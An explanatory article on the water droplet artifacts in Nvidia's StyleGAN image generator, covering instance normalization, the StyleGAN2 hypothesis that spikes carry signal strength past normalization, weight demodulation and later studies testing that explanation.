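# StyleGAN's water droplet artifacts and how the generator got around its normalization

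## How StyleGAN makes an image and what its normalization removes, 2017 to 2018

The water droplet artifacts are small, shiny blobs that appear in most pictures from StyleGAN, an image generator that researchers at the chip company Nvidia presented in December 2018. They first became known as a "dead giveaway" of fake portraits, a phrase from Which Face Is Real?'s online guide *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) then traced them to a normalization step inside the network in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, and the artifacts became known as an example of training getting around a network's design.

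### Training through a discriminator

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the type in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). It pairs two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, which may be a real one from the training collection or one from the generator, and returns an estimate of the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between them: one step adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it separates real from generated images better, and the next adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate on a real image x, G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z, and E for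 an average over many images. The discriminator's training then pushes the following quantity up, and the generator's training pushes it down:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Early in training, the generator learns little from this expression because the discriminator rejects its poor images with near certainty, so small improvements barely change the expression's value. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, and StyleGAN's main face model was trained this way.

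The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns from a gradient, which is traced back from the discriminator's score, through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated image, and then through the generator's layers. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would have improved the score. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that is discarded once the generator is trained. Nothing in this setup directly constrains the values inside the generator, so a layer may hold values of any size, in any pattern, as long as the finished image scores well.

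In theory, adversarial training should remove visible flaws, but real training doesn't guarantee the conditions that the theory assumes. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the optimum occurs when generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. At that point, the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real. Their proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step.

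GANs have since lost their lead to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps and have dominated the field since 2020, according to *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). GANs remain competitive at generating images in a single pass. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), Hyun, Lee and Heo built a GAN that scored better than the other one-pass models they compared it with.

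### Feature maps and convolution

Each layer of the generator produces a stack of feature maps, also called channels. Each map is a grid of numbers laid out like an image. One map might have large values wherever there is hair, and another along the edge of a jaw. Only the last step converts the maps into a picture in red, green and blue.

A convolution computes a new stack of maps from the old one. It calculates each value in a new map by taking a small window around the same position in every old map, multiplying each number in the windows by a learned weight, and adding up the results. The weights are the same at every position. With equal weights, a map whose values are ten times larger contributes ten times as much to the sum. The relative magnitudes of the maps' values are therefore information, since they set how much each feature counts in the next layer.

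### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN is based on ProGAN, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2017. ProGAN's training starts with 4×4 pixel images and doubles the resolution in steps until it reaches 1024×1024. At each step, new layers are faded in to both the generator and the discriminator. The networks learn the large structure of a face first and the details later. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) kept this schedule but started at 8×8. They also kept ProGAN's discriminator and redesigned the generator.

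An ordinary generator takes in random numbers only at its first layer. StyleGAN's generator first passes a latent code of 512 random numbers through a mapping network, eight fully connected layers that output another 512 numbers, called w. The mapping network helps because the latent code has to follow a fixed random distribution, while w can be arranged in whatever way makes the features of a face easiest to vary separately. For every layer in the rest of the generator, a learned affine transform (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) then turns w into a style, which consists of one scale and one shift for each feature map in that layer.

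The image starts from a block of 512 maps of 4×4 values. Training sets these values, which are then the same for every image. The network has eighteen layers, two at each of nine resolutions from 4×4 to 1024×1024. After each convolution, it adds noise and then applies the style for that layer. A final convolution combines the last maps into red, green and blue. In *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, the writer Gwern calls everything apart from the mapping network, the noise, and the styles with their normalization "a vanilla architecture".

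Since the starting block never changes, all differences between faces come from the styles and the noise. The noise is a fresh grid of random values at each layer, which the network multiplies by a learned factor for each map before adding it. The values vary by position and determine details such as where single hairs and freckles fall. Changing them doesn't change the person's identity or pose. A style applies the same scale and shift across an entire map, so it affects the whole image.

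### Adaptive instance normalization

The operation that applies the style has two parts, and the first is the one that matters for the droplets. It comes from style transfer, the task of repainting a photograph in the manner of some artwork. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, observed that the contrast of the repainted picture should come from the artwork, so the network ought to discard the contrast of the photograph. They got this by rescaling each feature map of each image separately, to mean zero and standard deviation one:

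(x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the value at one position, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all positions in that one map. The operation was meant from the start to remove information about magnitude.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, argued that what instance normalization removes is broader than contrast. When they gave all training images the same contrast beforehand, it still helped about as much as before. When they gave all of them the same style beforehand, most of its advantage disappeared. On their account the mean and standard deviation of a map carry much of an image's style: a map that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke has a high average in a painting full of such strokes. Their adaptive version, AdaIN, normalizes the photograph's maps and then gives each one the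 mean and standard deviation of the matching map from the painting. StyleGAN has no painting to copy from, so it takes the two numbers from w:

AdaIN(x) = scale × (x − mean) / standard deviation + shift

Normalization keeps the styles of different layers separate. Without it, if one style doubled the values in a feature map, the next style would multiply those doubled values again, and the effects would accumulate through to the final image. Each AdaIN operation removes the overall level and scale left by the previous style. Karras and colleagues explain that each style therefore controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it.

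They showed the result by taking the styles for some resolutions from one face and the rest from another. Styles at 4×4 and 8×8 brought over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. Those at 16×16 and 32×32 brought over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from 64×64 upward brought over mainly the color scheme and fine texture. This separate control over coarse and fine features was a large part of StyleGAN's appeal, and it depends on the normalization step, which erases magnitudes.

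### What gets lost

Suppose one feature map holds the values 1, 2 and 3, and another holds 10, 20 and 30. The first has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so normalization changes its values to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The second has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so its values also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The normalized maps no longer show that one was ten times stronger. Multiplying a map by any positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the normalized values unchanged, so normalization preserves only the pattern within the map.

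The style can again make one map stronger than the other, but the affine transform computes the scales from w, without using the feature maps. If the convolutions produce a tenfold difference between two features in a particular face, that ratio reaches the next layer only if the affine transform also produces it.

The formula calculates the mean and standard deviation from the map itself, so changing the value at one position changes both, and therefore the output at every other position.

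ProGAN also normalizes its generator's signals, but across channels and not across positions. Its pixel normalization takes all the values at one pixel, one from each channel, and divides them by their root mean square:

value / √(average of the squared values at that pixel + 0.00000001)

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. In the example, the first position holds 1 in one map and 10 in the other. Dividing both by their root mean square, 7.1, gives 0.14 and 1.41, so the second value is still ten times the first.

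| | Weak map | Strong map | Strong relative to weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | Ten times |
| Instance normalization | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | Equal |
| Pixel normalization | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | Ten times |

Pixel normalization also removes information. In the last row, the values no longer rise from left to right, partly because the example is so small and both of its maps rise together. With hundreds of channels that rise and fall in different places, most of the spatial pattern would remain. Karras and colleagues added pixel normalization in 2017 because competition between generator and discriminator can drive the signals in both networks to ever larger values. They were surprised that such a "heavy-handed constraint" did not seem to harm the generator, and with most datasets it changed little. StyleGAN dropped pixel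 normalization, which preserves the ratios between channels, and relied on a normalization that erases them.

### How researchers score the images

Three scores come up repeatedly in work on StyleGAN. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to the features that an image classifier called Inception extracts from real images and the other to the features it extracts from generated images. A lower FID is better. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, by Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), defines precision as the share of generated images whose features fall inside the region that real images cover, and recall as the share of real images whose features fall inside the region that generated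 images cover.

FID combines quality and variety into one number, which can mislead. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several StyleGAN setups and found two with almost the same FID, although one made good but less varied pictures and nearly all the pictures from the other were broken. Researchers compute all of these scores separately from training, which adjusts the generator's weights using only the discriminator's feedback.

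On 70,000 portraits from Flickr, Karras and colleagues measured an FID of 8.04 for ProGAN and 5.25 for a better-tuned version of it. Adding the mapping network and AdaIN together lowered this to 4.85, and the full StyleGAN reached 4.40. But a traditional generator with a mapping network in front of it, and no styles, already scored 4.87. Going by these figures, AdaIN did very little for FID when it was added, and its main benefit was control.

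Normalization stopped the sizes from accumulating, but control over the styles also depended on how the network was trained. When Karras and colleagues combined styles from two latent codes in a network trained on only one code at a time, FID rose from 4.42 to 8.22, because the layers had come to depend on their neighbors receiving matching styles. In a network trained with two codes mixed in 90 percent of its images, the same test raised FID only from 4.40 to 5.11.

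## The blobs people saw and the explanation Nvidia's researchers gave, 2019

### Gwern's anime faces

Nvidia released StyleGAN's code and trained models on February 4, 2019, and people outside the company soon began training it on their own pictures. One of them was Gwern, who had spent several years trying to generate anime faces with about a dozen other networks. Most of those attempts collapsed or never got beyond fuzzy images. ProGAN worked, but it took more than three weeks on Gwern's two consumer graphics cards to produce reasonable faces.

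Gwern trained StyleGAN on faces cropped from Danbooru2018, a collection of more than three million tagged anime illustrations. The model generates faces at 512×512 pixels. By March 8, 2019, it had trained on about 21 million images, counting repeats, which took roughly 38 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day). Gwern rated the quality as OK and set up a public website, This Waifu Does Not Exist, to show the faces.

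In *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, Gwern describes blobs that often appeared or moved around during training. They persisted late in training, in otherwise good pictures. Gwern had never seen another GAN produce anything like them, and thought that such large, obvious blobs indicated a weakness somewhere in StyleGAN. StyleGAN kept ProGAN's discriminator and most of its training schedule, so if ProGAN made no blobs, the likely source was something StyleGAN had added, such as the noise or the styles with their normalization.

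In videos of training, the blobs seemed to turn gradually into eyes, hair or glasses. Gwern guessed from this that the generator put a featureless blob in about the right place, and that training then refined it into something useful.

Gwern suggested that anyone bothered by the blobs lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nvidia had used a rate of 0.003 with 32 images per step. Gwern could fit only eight images per step, and found that a rate of 0.001 or 0.0003 often worked better once the faces were good. Gwern hoped training would then settle where "the necessary blob is hidden away somewhere unobtrusive". The word "necessary" fits Nvidia's later explanation better than the raw-material guess, but the advice may come from before or after the Nvidia paper, because Gwern has revised the tutorial since 2019 and it now gives both the guess and Nvidia's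 explanation without dating either.

All of this evidence comes from looking at pictures, and the tutorial includes no count of how many faces contained a blob. Gwern recommended switching off FID during training because it relies on a classifier trained on photographs and may not measure drawings well.

### Cracks, a separate problem

Gwern also saw fine wrinkles, like the crazing on old ceramics, spreading over skin and areas of flat color. These "cracks" appeared toward the end of training, and came especially fast when Gwern continued training an existing model on a small new collection. The only remedies were to stop training or add more pictures. Gwern therefore suspected overfitting, meaning that the generator had begun to memorize noise in the fine detail of its training images. Blobs, by contrast, showed up throughout training.

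A second explanation, which Gwern labels as more speculative, is that the cracks are fine patterns that fool a discriminator because it examines images at only one scale. Gwern adds that cracks reportedly don't occur in StyleGAN2, and describes its discriminator as multi-scale. That description doesn't match the StyleGAN2 paper, in which Karras and colleagues tested a discriminator that also receives smaller copies of each image but chose a different design for the final network. If StyleGAN2 is free of cracks, a multi-scale discriminator is probably not the reason.

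At least one other person saw the cracks that year. Derek (2019), in *StyleGAN 1*, described training the network on about 38,000 photographs of vases from museums and auction houses. After 8.5 to 9 million images, progress slowed sharply and the "elephant wrinkles" from Gwern's tutorial appeared. Derek's collection was about half the size of Nvidia's face dataset, which is consistent with overfitting, though a single run can't show whether that was the cause. The post is from June 2019, so Gwern had publicly described the cracks about six months before Nvidia explained the droplets.

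### Blobs on photographic faces

In February 2019, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West launched Which Face Is Real?, a game in which players try to tell real portraits from ones generated by StyleGAN. Their guide for players compares the blobs to water splotches on old photographic prints. The blobs could appear anywhere, but they often appeared where the hair met the background. Since these were photographic faces, neither the anime drawings nor Gwern's training settings could be the cause.

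The guide lists many other signs of a fake, including crooked eyeglasses, mismatched earrings and a third incisor, all of which are poor imitations of things in real portraits. Real portraits contain nothing like the blobs, so the generator's trouble with drawing difficult things isn't enough to explain them. Bergstrom and West didn't propose a cause, but they expected future algorithms to be free of the problem. Karras and colleagues cited the guide as their source when they wrote that many observers had noticed StyleGAN's artifacts.

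### What Nvidia's researchers found inside the generator

Karras and colleagues posted their explanation in December 2019, in the paper that introduced StyleGAN2. They had examined the feature maps inside the generator as well as the finished pictures. The droplet starts to appear at a resolution of around 64×64, is present in all feature maps from there on, and becomes stronger as the resolution increases. It is in the feature maps even when the finished picture has no obvious blob.

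Counting visible blobs therefore underestimates how common the problem is, because a face that looks clean usually has a droplet in its feature maps too. The finding also counts against Gwern's early guess that droplets were raw material for features such as eyes and hair. If they were, they should have turned into those features by the end of training, but Nvidia's fully trained network still produced a droplet for nearly every face. Gwern may still have described the videos accurately. Training keeps changing the weights, so a droplet can move, and if it drifts away while an eye forms in its place, the blob could appear to become an eye.

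Karras and colleagues traced the droplets to AdaIN, which erases information about how strong the feature maps are relative to each other. They proposed that the generator was "sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization" by creating a spike, a small area of values so large that they dominate the map's statistics. The spike would then determine how much normalization scales down the rest of the map.

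Karras and colleagues described this sneaking as intentional, but the mechanism doesn't require intention. Training only has to arrive at weights that produce a spike and keep them because the images score better. In the introduction, they present it as a finding that the generator creates droplets to circumvent a design flaw, but in the analysis they call this a hypothesis, which is more accurate.

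The paper traces other artifacts, unrelated to the droplets, to progressive growing, the practice of adding layers during training. For example, teeth and eyes could stay in one place as a face turned, then jump to another.

### How one pixel sets the scale of a whole map

A small example shows why a spike would work. A 64×64 feature map has 4,096 positions. Suppose half hold +1 and half hold −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization changes nothing. The contrast, meaning the difference between high and low pixels, is 2.

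Changing one pixel to 320 raises the mean only to about 0.08, because the average spreads the change over 4,096 positions. The standard deviation rises much more because it depends on squared values, and 320 squared is 102,400, which is 25 times the sum of all the other squares. It goes from 1 to about √(1 + 25), or 5.1. Normalization divides every pixel by this number, so the contrast between ordinary pixels drops from 2 to about 0.39, although their values before normalization are the same. With a pixel of 640, the contrast drops to about 0.20.

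For a spike of height H, the contrast after normalization is very nearly:

2 / √(1 + H² / 4096)

Once H is well above 64, this is close to 128 / H, so doubling the spike halves the contrast of everything else.

| Height of the spike | Standard deviation of the map | Contrast of ordinary pixels after normalization | Spike after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | 1.0 | 2.00 | – |
| 64 | 1.4 | 1.41 | 45 |
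| 320 | 5.1 | 0.39 | 63 |
| 640 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 64 |

The spike's own value barely changes between the last two rows. A single pixel among 4,096 can't go above 64 after normalization, however large it was before, so a taller spike has almost all of its effect on the other pixels. A blob works as well as a single pixel, since four pixels of 160 have the same effect as one of 320.

A spike can control signal strength in two ways. Its height can vary from face to face to adjust the strength of the rest of the map, or it can stay fixed at a very large value so that normalization preserves most of the difference in strength between maps. If one map has values of ±1 and another has values of ±10, normalization would ordinarily give both a contrast of 2 and erase the tenfold difference. But if both maps also contain a pixel of 6,400, their standard deviations are almost the same, 100.0 and 100.5.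 Dividing by them leaves contrasts of 0.020 and 0.199, so the second map is still about ten times as strong as the first. A style that multiplied both maps by 100 would then almost restore their original strength, including the spike.

This arithmetic establishes that a spike could carry signal strength through AdaIN. Whether StyleGAN's spikes do so is a question for experiments.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

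Karras and colleagues' main evidence is that the droplets disappear completely when they remove the normalization step from the generator. They note that removing it also improves FID slightly, but they lose separate control over coarse and fine features, because a single style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more. In their new generator, they replaced normalization with a milder correction, weight demodulation, and the droplets disappeared there too.

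This is good evidence that the droplets depend on instance normalization, but weaker evidence about their purpose. Any explanation in which normalization causes the droplets predicts that they will disappear without it, whether or not they carry information. Tan, Wen and Yang, for instance, later attributed the droplets to a "selective escalation of activation magnitudes" promoted by StyleGAN's architecture, in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021). The slight improvement in FID does suggest that normalization was hindering the generation of good images, as the hypothesis requires.

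The rare images without a droplet bear more directly on its purpose. Karras and colleagues estimate that the droplet is missing from perhaps 0.1 percent of StyleGAN's images, and that these come out severely corrupted. Karras, Laine and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material*, followed one successful and one corrupted image through the layers:

- At 64×64, the feature maps of the two images look much alike, and in the successful one a droplet is starting to form.
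- At 128×128, the successful image has a clear droplet and the corrupted one has none. The facial features in the corrupted image's normalized map are stronger as a result.
- At 256×256, the signal in the corrupted image overshoots.
- At higher resolutions, several stray droplets form in the corrupted image, while the single droplet in the successful one increasingly dominates its maps.

The arithmetic predicts the second step. In the 64×64 example, removing a spike of 320 would raise the contrast of the ordinary pixels from 0.39 to 2, about a fivefold increase. If training had fitted the next layers to the weaker signal, the new one would be far too strong for them, and their output would overshoot. Karras and colleagues conclude that the generator "fully relies" on the droplet.

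That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison involves only one pair of images, and the figure of 0.1 percent is a rough estimate. The researchers also didn't change anything in the two images, so they couldn't rule out that an unusual latent code disturbed the layers around 128×128 in a way that both prevented the droplet and ruined the face. A more direct test would be to erase the spike from the feature maps of a good image and see whether the face becomes distorted, or to add one to a failing image and see whether it recovers. The StyleGAN2 paper doesn't report either experiment.

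### What the spike might carry

Karras and colleagues didn't identify what information the spike carries, and it isn't obvious why the generator would need a spike. If a feature should be strong in a particular face, the affine transform could already give it a large scale.

One possible answer is that the affine transform is too simple. The best strength for a feature may depend on w in a way that a stack of convolutions can compute but a single matrix multiplication can't. The mapping network might compensate by arranging w differently, so this explanation isn't certain either.

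Mixing two latent codes during training suggests another reason for the spike. Just after the styles switch from the first code to the second, a layer takes its scales from the second, which contains no information about how strong the first had made each feature. The feature maps contain that information until normalization erases it, and a spike could preserve it.

Measuring the spike's height could help decide between these possibilities. If the height differs between faces, the spike may control the strength of the rest of the signal. If it is always the same, the spike may serve to keep normalization from having much effect. If it changes when only the earlier styles change, the spike carries information about them. The StyleGAN2 paper contains pictures of the spikes but no such measurements.

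### Why the discriminator didn't get rid of the droplets

Training should have penalized the droplets, because they appear consistently in generated images and not in real photographs. Karras and colleagues call the droplets' persistence "puzzling" for this reason, but don't explain why the discriminator failed to eliminate them.

In the revised part of the tutorial, Gwern reports Nvidia's conclusion that the generator was working around a flaw in StyleGAN's use of AdaIN. Gwern argues that the blobs "are in fact doing something useful", so it is no surprise that the discriminator fails to correct them.

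This is plausible because the generator's gradient comes from the score of the whole image, not from the droplet alone. Shrinking the spike makes the droplet fainter, but it also strengthens the signal everywhere else in the map, which can damage the face because later layers have adapted to a weaker signal. If that damage lowers the score more than the fainter droplet raises it, training will keep the spike, even if the discriminator detects the droplet every time. A generator without droplets might score better, but many layers would have to change together, and a series of small training steps may never produce that change.

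Gwern's answer also fits where the droplets appear. If the generator needs a spike somewhere but is penalized when the spike is visible, training should favor inconspicuous spots. Bergstrom and West often found the splotches at the edge of the hair, and Karras and colleagues found droplets in the feature maps of images that had no obvious blob.

Still, this is only an argument, because neither Gwern nor Karras and colleagues report how the discriminator scored the droplets. The discriminator may simply have detected them badly. One could test this by retouching the blobs out of finished portraits and running both versions through the discriminator. If the retouched portraits scored clearly higher, that would mean the discriminator had been penalizing the droplets and they had persisted through training anyway.

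## The redesigned generator and later tests of the explanation, 2019 to 2025

### Why Nvidia's researchers kept a form of normalization

Deleting instance normalization would have removed the droplets and slightly improved FID, but it would also have removed separate control over coarse and fine features. Karras and colleagues also ruled out batch normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation over a batch of training images, because at high resolution a batch contains too few images for that.

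Karras and colleagues wanted a correction that would cancel the overall effect of each style without forcing every feature map to the same statistics. They first simplified the generator. The original network added noise and biases (learned constants) while a style was still being applied, so a style with large scales reduced the relative effect of both. They moved these additions to after the normalization, where their effect was more predictable. They then found that they no longer needed to subtract the mean, so they removed that step and dropped the shift from the style. A style in StyleGAN2 is only a list of scales, one for each feature map.

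### Weight demodulation

The replacement works on the weights of the convolution and leaves the feature maps alone. Karras and colleagues derive it in three steps.

The first step moves the style into the weights. Tripling a feature map before a convolution has the same effect as tripling every weight that the convolution applies to that map. If sᵢ is the style's scale for input map i, the new weights are:

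w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ × wᵢⱼₖ

Here j is the number of the output map and k is a position in the convolution's small window.

The second step predicts how much the output will vary. Assume that all the input values are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of one. Multiplying a value by a weight multiplies its variance (the standard deviation squared) by the square of the weight, and the variances of independent values add up. Output map j should therefore have this standard deviation:

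σⱼ = √(sum of w′ᵢⱼₖ² over all i and k)

The third step divides the weights by this number, which should bring the output back to a standard deviation of one:

w″ᵢⱼₖ = w′ᵢⱼₖ / √(sum of w′ᵢⱼₖ² + a tiny constant)

In a convolution with two input maps, a one-pixel window, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, style scales of 3 and 1 change the weights to 1.8 and 0.8. The predicted standard deviation is √(3.24 + 0.64), or 1.97, and dividing by it gives final weights of 0.91 and 0.41. The first weight was smaller than the second and is now more than twice as large. Scales of 30 and 10 would give the same final weights, so a style can change the balance between maps but can't make the whole signal grow.

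The divisor in demodulation depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike of any brightness leaves it unchanged and can't scale down the rest of the map. A spike is also less useful to the generator, because demodulation doesn't erase differences in a feature's strength between faces.

The prediction can be wrong, however. If the input maps have a standard deviation of 5, the output in the example will also have a standard deviation of about 5. If the two maps have a standard deviation of 1 but are identical, their contributions add up fully and the output has a standard deviation of 1.32. Karras and colleagues therefore describe demodulation as weaker than instance normalization.

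### What the change did to the scores

Karras and colleagues compared the original StyleGAN with a version that had the new normalization, on the Flickr portraits and on photographs of cars.

| | Faces, original | Faces, demodulation | Cars, original | Cars, demodulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Precision | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Recall | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.488 |
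| Path length | 212.1 | 175.4 | 1484.5 | 862.4 |

Path length measures how much the image changes when w changes slightly, and a lower value means smoother changes. The face figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave 195.9 and 173.8.

On faces, FID hardly changed even though the droplets had disappeared, so it is evidently a poor detector of droplets. The result also fits the idea that the spike was an effective workaround. If the old generator could already use it to control signal strength well enough, removing the need for it would help little.

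Precision fell and recall rose, so the new generator covered more of the real data but produced a slightly smaller share of convincing images. Karras and colleagues consider this a good exchange because truncation, which pulls latent codes toward the average, lets users trade recall for precision afterward, but not the reverse.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of demodulation, because Karras and colleagues made the preparatory changes in the same step and also replaced the separate noise factors for each map with one shared factor per layer. They report that the preparatory changes had a neutral or slightly positive effect on the scores.

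StyleGAN2 is better known for its final FID of 2.84 on faces than for fixing the droplets, and little of the improvement in FID came from that fix. FID was still 4.34 after the researchers had added demodulation and made two changes to the regularization. It fell to 3.31 when they dropped progressive growing and redesigned both networks, and to 2.84 when they made the networks larger.

### A patch for trained networks

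StyleGAN2 had to be trained from scratch. In December 2019, the same month as Nvidia's explanation, Stas Podgorskiy instead modified the original generator. The code repository, *stylegan_blobless* (podgorskiy, 2019), offers StyleGAN "without blobs (without retraining)".

Whether this conflicts with Nvidia's conclusion that the generator fully relies on the droplet depends on what the patch does to the mean and standard deviation that the spike produced. A patch could keep those two numbers and erase only the bright spot, or it could leave the spike in place until the last layers and paint over it there. In either case, the rest of each map would have the strength that later layers had adapted to, and the face should survive. If a patch instead recomputed the statistics without the spike, the rest of the map would become several times stronger. Faces that survived that change would count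 against the hypothesis. A clean picture alone is therefore not evidence for or against Nvidia's explanation.

In a Reddit discussion of the patch, titled *Removing blob artifact from StyleGAN generations without retraining. Inspired by StyleGAN2*, Podgorskiy (posting as stpidhorskyi) recalled an earlier theory about the spikes. Podgorskiy had noticed that they were positive and guessed that they let the network make the rest of a map mostly negative. Instance normalization sets each map's mean to zero, so a tall enough spike can push every other pixel below zero. In a 64×64 map of +1s and −1s, a pixel of 6,400 raises the mean to about 1.6, which is then subtracted from every pixel. But StyleGAN's style adds a shift to each map right after normalization, which could make the map negative without a spike. Podgorskiy didn't know why negative maps would be useful, and found Nvidia's explanation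 very plausible.

Testing a generator that normalizes only the standard deviation could distinguish between the two ideas. The spikes should disappear if they exist to shift the mean, and remain if they exist to control signal strength. Karras and colleagues built such a generator while developing demodulation, but they don't report whether it produced droplets.

### Could the droplets be an accident?

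In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang argue that the droplets start by chance and have no function. Every layer adds random noise and has up to 512 feature maps, so some map will probably contain a small area of unusually large values. Later layers pass this area on, and instance normalization amplifies it.

The last step can be calculated. Suppose that a spot covers a fraction α of a map, that its pixels all have the value m, and that the rest of the map is close to zero. The mean is then αm and the standard deviation is m√(α(1 − α)). After normalization, the value of the spot is:

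(m − αm) / (m√(α(1 − α))) = √((1 − α)/α)

The original height m cancels out, so the normalized value depends only on the size of the spot. Tan, Wen and Yang found that the spots covered only three or four pixels in 32×32 maps. A spot of four pixels out of 1,024 has a normalized value of about 16, compared with 1.7 for a facial feature that fills a quarter of the map.

Normalization amplifies a spot relative to the other maps. Within a map, it subtracts the same number from every pixel and divides every pixel by the same number, so the spot doesn't stand out any more than it did before. But a map containing only a faint speck comes out with a peak of 16, and when the next convolution adds the maps together, the speck can outweigh the facial features from other maps.

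The account also explains the droplets' appearance. With a 3×3 window, pixels in the middle of a spot have more bright neighbors than those at its edge, so the middle stays brightest and the spot becomes round. A very small spot may not survive the convolutions, while a large one gains little from normalization. Tan, Wen and Yang argue that the droplets therefore fall within a narrow range of sizes, and that usually only the strongest persists.

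### Noise moves the droplets but doesn't create them

Tan, Wen and Yang first kept the latent code fixed and generated the same face several times with different noise. The face barely changed, but the artifact moved. They concluded that the noise triggers the artifacts and that the learned generator isn't the source.

Their other experiments contradict this. When they trained StyleGAN without noise, the artifacts still appeared. Noise can therefore influence where a droplet forms, but it isn't necessary for one to form.

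They then looked for the droplets' origin by setting single feature maps to zero in the network without noise. At 8×8, removing just the map with the strongest activation at the droplet's position moved the droplet, and removing the strongest map at the new position moved it again. At 128×128, removing maps changed only the droplet's color or texture, and it stayed in place even when just one map was left. By that stage the spot is in all the maps, as Karras and colleagues had also observed.

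The same 8×8 map determined the droplet's position in many images, and the style gave that map an unusually large scale and shift. Much of the scale and shift came from the constant part of the affine transform, which is learned in training and is the same for every face. The generator had therefore learned to amplify a map that helps to place the droplet, so the evidence for a purely accidental origin is weak.

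None of these interventions produced a face without a droplet. They couldn't test Nvidia's claim that such a face would fall apart.

### Seven changes to StyleGAN

Tan, Wen and Yang undid StyleGAN's differences from ProGAN one at a time and retrained the network to find out which part was responsible. In a further test, they changed the training images.

| Change | Droplets afterward? |
|---|---|
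| Train on CelebA, another collection of faces | Yes |
| Remove the mapping network | Yes |
| Use a traditional input | Yes |
| Remove the noise | Yes |
| Remove the blurring | Yes |
| Remove the style's scale and shift, but keep instance normalization | Yes |
| Replace instance normalization with pixel normalization | No |

This is useful confirmation from outside Nvidia, although Tan, Wen and Yang judged the pictures by eye and give no count of droplets. Droplets appeared even without the style's scale and shift, so carrying the effects of one style past the next can't be a spike's only function.

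The test with pixel normalization doesn't show whether the droplets were an accident or a workaround. Pixel normalization keeps the ratios between maps, which removes the need for a workaround. But it also gives every pixel the same root mean square across channels, so a spot ten times as strong as its surroundings in every map comes out no stronger than they are. Droplets of the kind seen in StyleGAN would therefore be impossible under pixel normalization, whether or not they were a workaround.

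Demodulation is more informative because it doesn't flatten bright spots. The generator could still make a spike, but the spike would no longer control the rest of the map. With demodulation, the droplets disappear. But the accidental account predicts the same result, since demodulation doesn't amplify small spots the way instance normalization does.

The corrupted faces without droplets are harder to explain if the droplets are an accident. If a droplet were only a blemish, an image without one should look better than the others. The droplets could have begun by accident, and later layers could then have adapted to the weaker signal around them. That would explain the corruption, but it would also mean that the trained generator depends on the spike. It would still be unclear how the spike first arose, and observing the feature maps from the start of training might settle that.

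### A mixture of two normalizations

Pixel normalization got rid of the droplets, but the faces were worse than StyleGAN's. Tan, Wen and Yang therefore combined the two methods in what they call pixel-instance normalization:

output = ρ × pixel-normalized value + (1 − ρ) × instance-normalized value

Each feature map has its own ρ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts. Every ρ starts at 0, which is equivalent to the original StyleGAN. In the samples shown, the trained network made no droplets, and its faces looked better than those from a network with pixel normalization alone.

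Early layers mostly kept instance normalization, while later layers mostly switched to pixel normalization. Tan, Wen and Yang suggest that instance normalization helps apply the styles early on, and that pixel normalization later stops large values from escalating. The result also fits Nvidia's hypothesis well. Pixel normalization directly preserves the relative strength of feature maps, and when the later layers could use it, they learned to do so and the spikes disappeared. But the droplets are also visible flaws, so the discriminator may simply have pushed the later layers toward a normalization that can't produce them.

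### Large features in StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3

Demodulation assumes that the input maps have a standard deviation of one. In *Feature Proliferation*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 10,000 images from StyleGAN2 and found that it doesn't hold. They argue that the error lets abnormally large features spread through the network.

If one input to a convolution is far larger than the others, the output will largely be a copy of it. When this happens in many output maps, the next layer receives many copies of the same feature, and even more of its outputs resemble that feature. Song and colleagues call this growth from layer to layer feature proliferation. In the images they examined, it often led to visible damage, such as patches of color on a face or background intruding on it.

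They tested the connection in both directions. In a damaged image, they set one spreading feature map in the third layer to zero, and the damage largely went away. When they inserted the large features into a good image, similar damage appeared. These results make a good case that the large features cause the damage, at least in the examples shown. The research on droplets lacks this kind of intervention.

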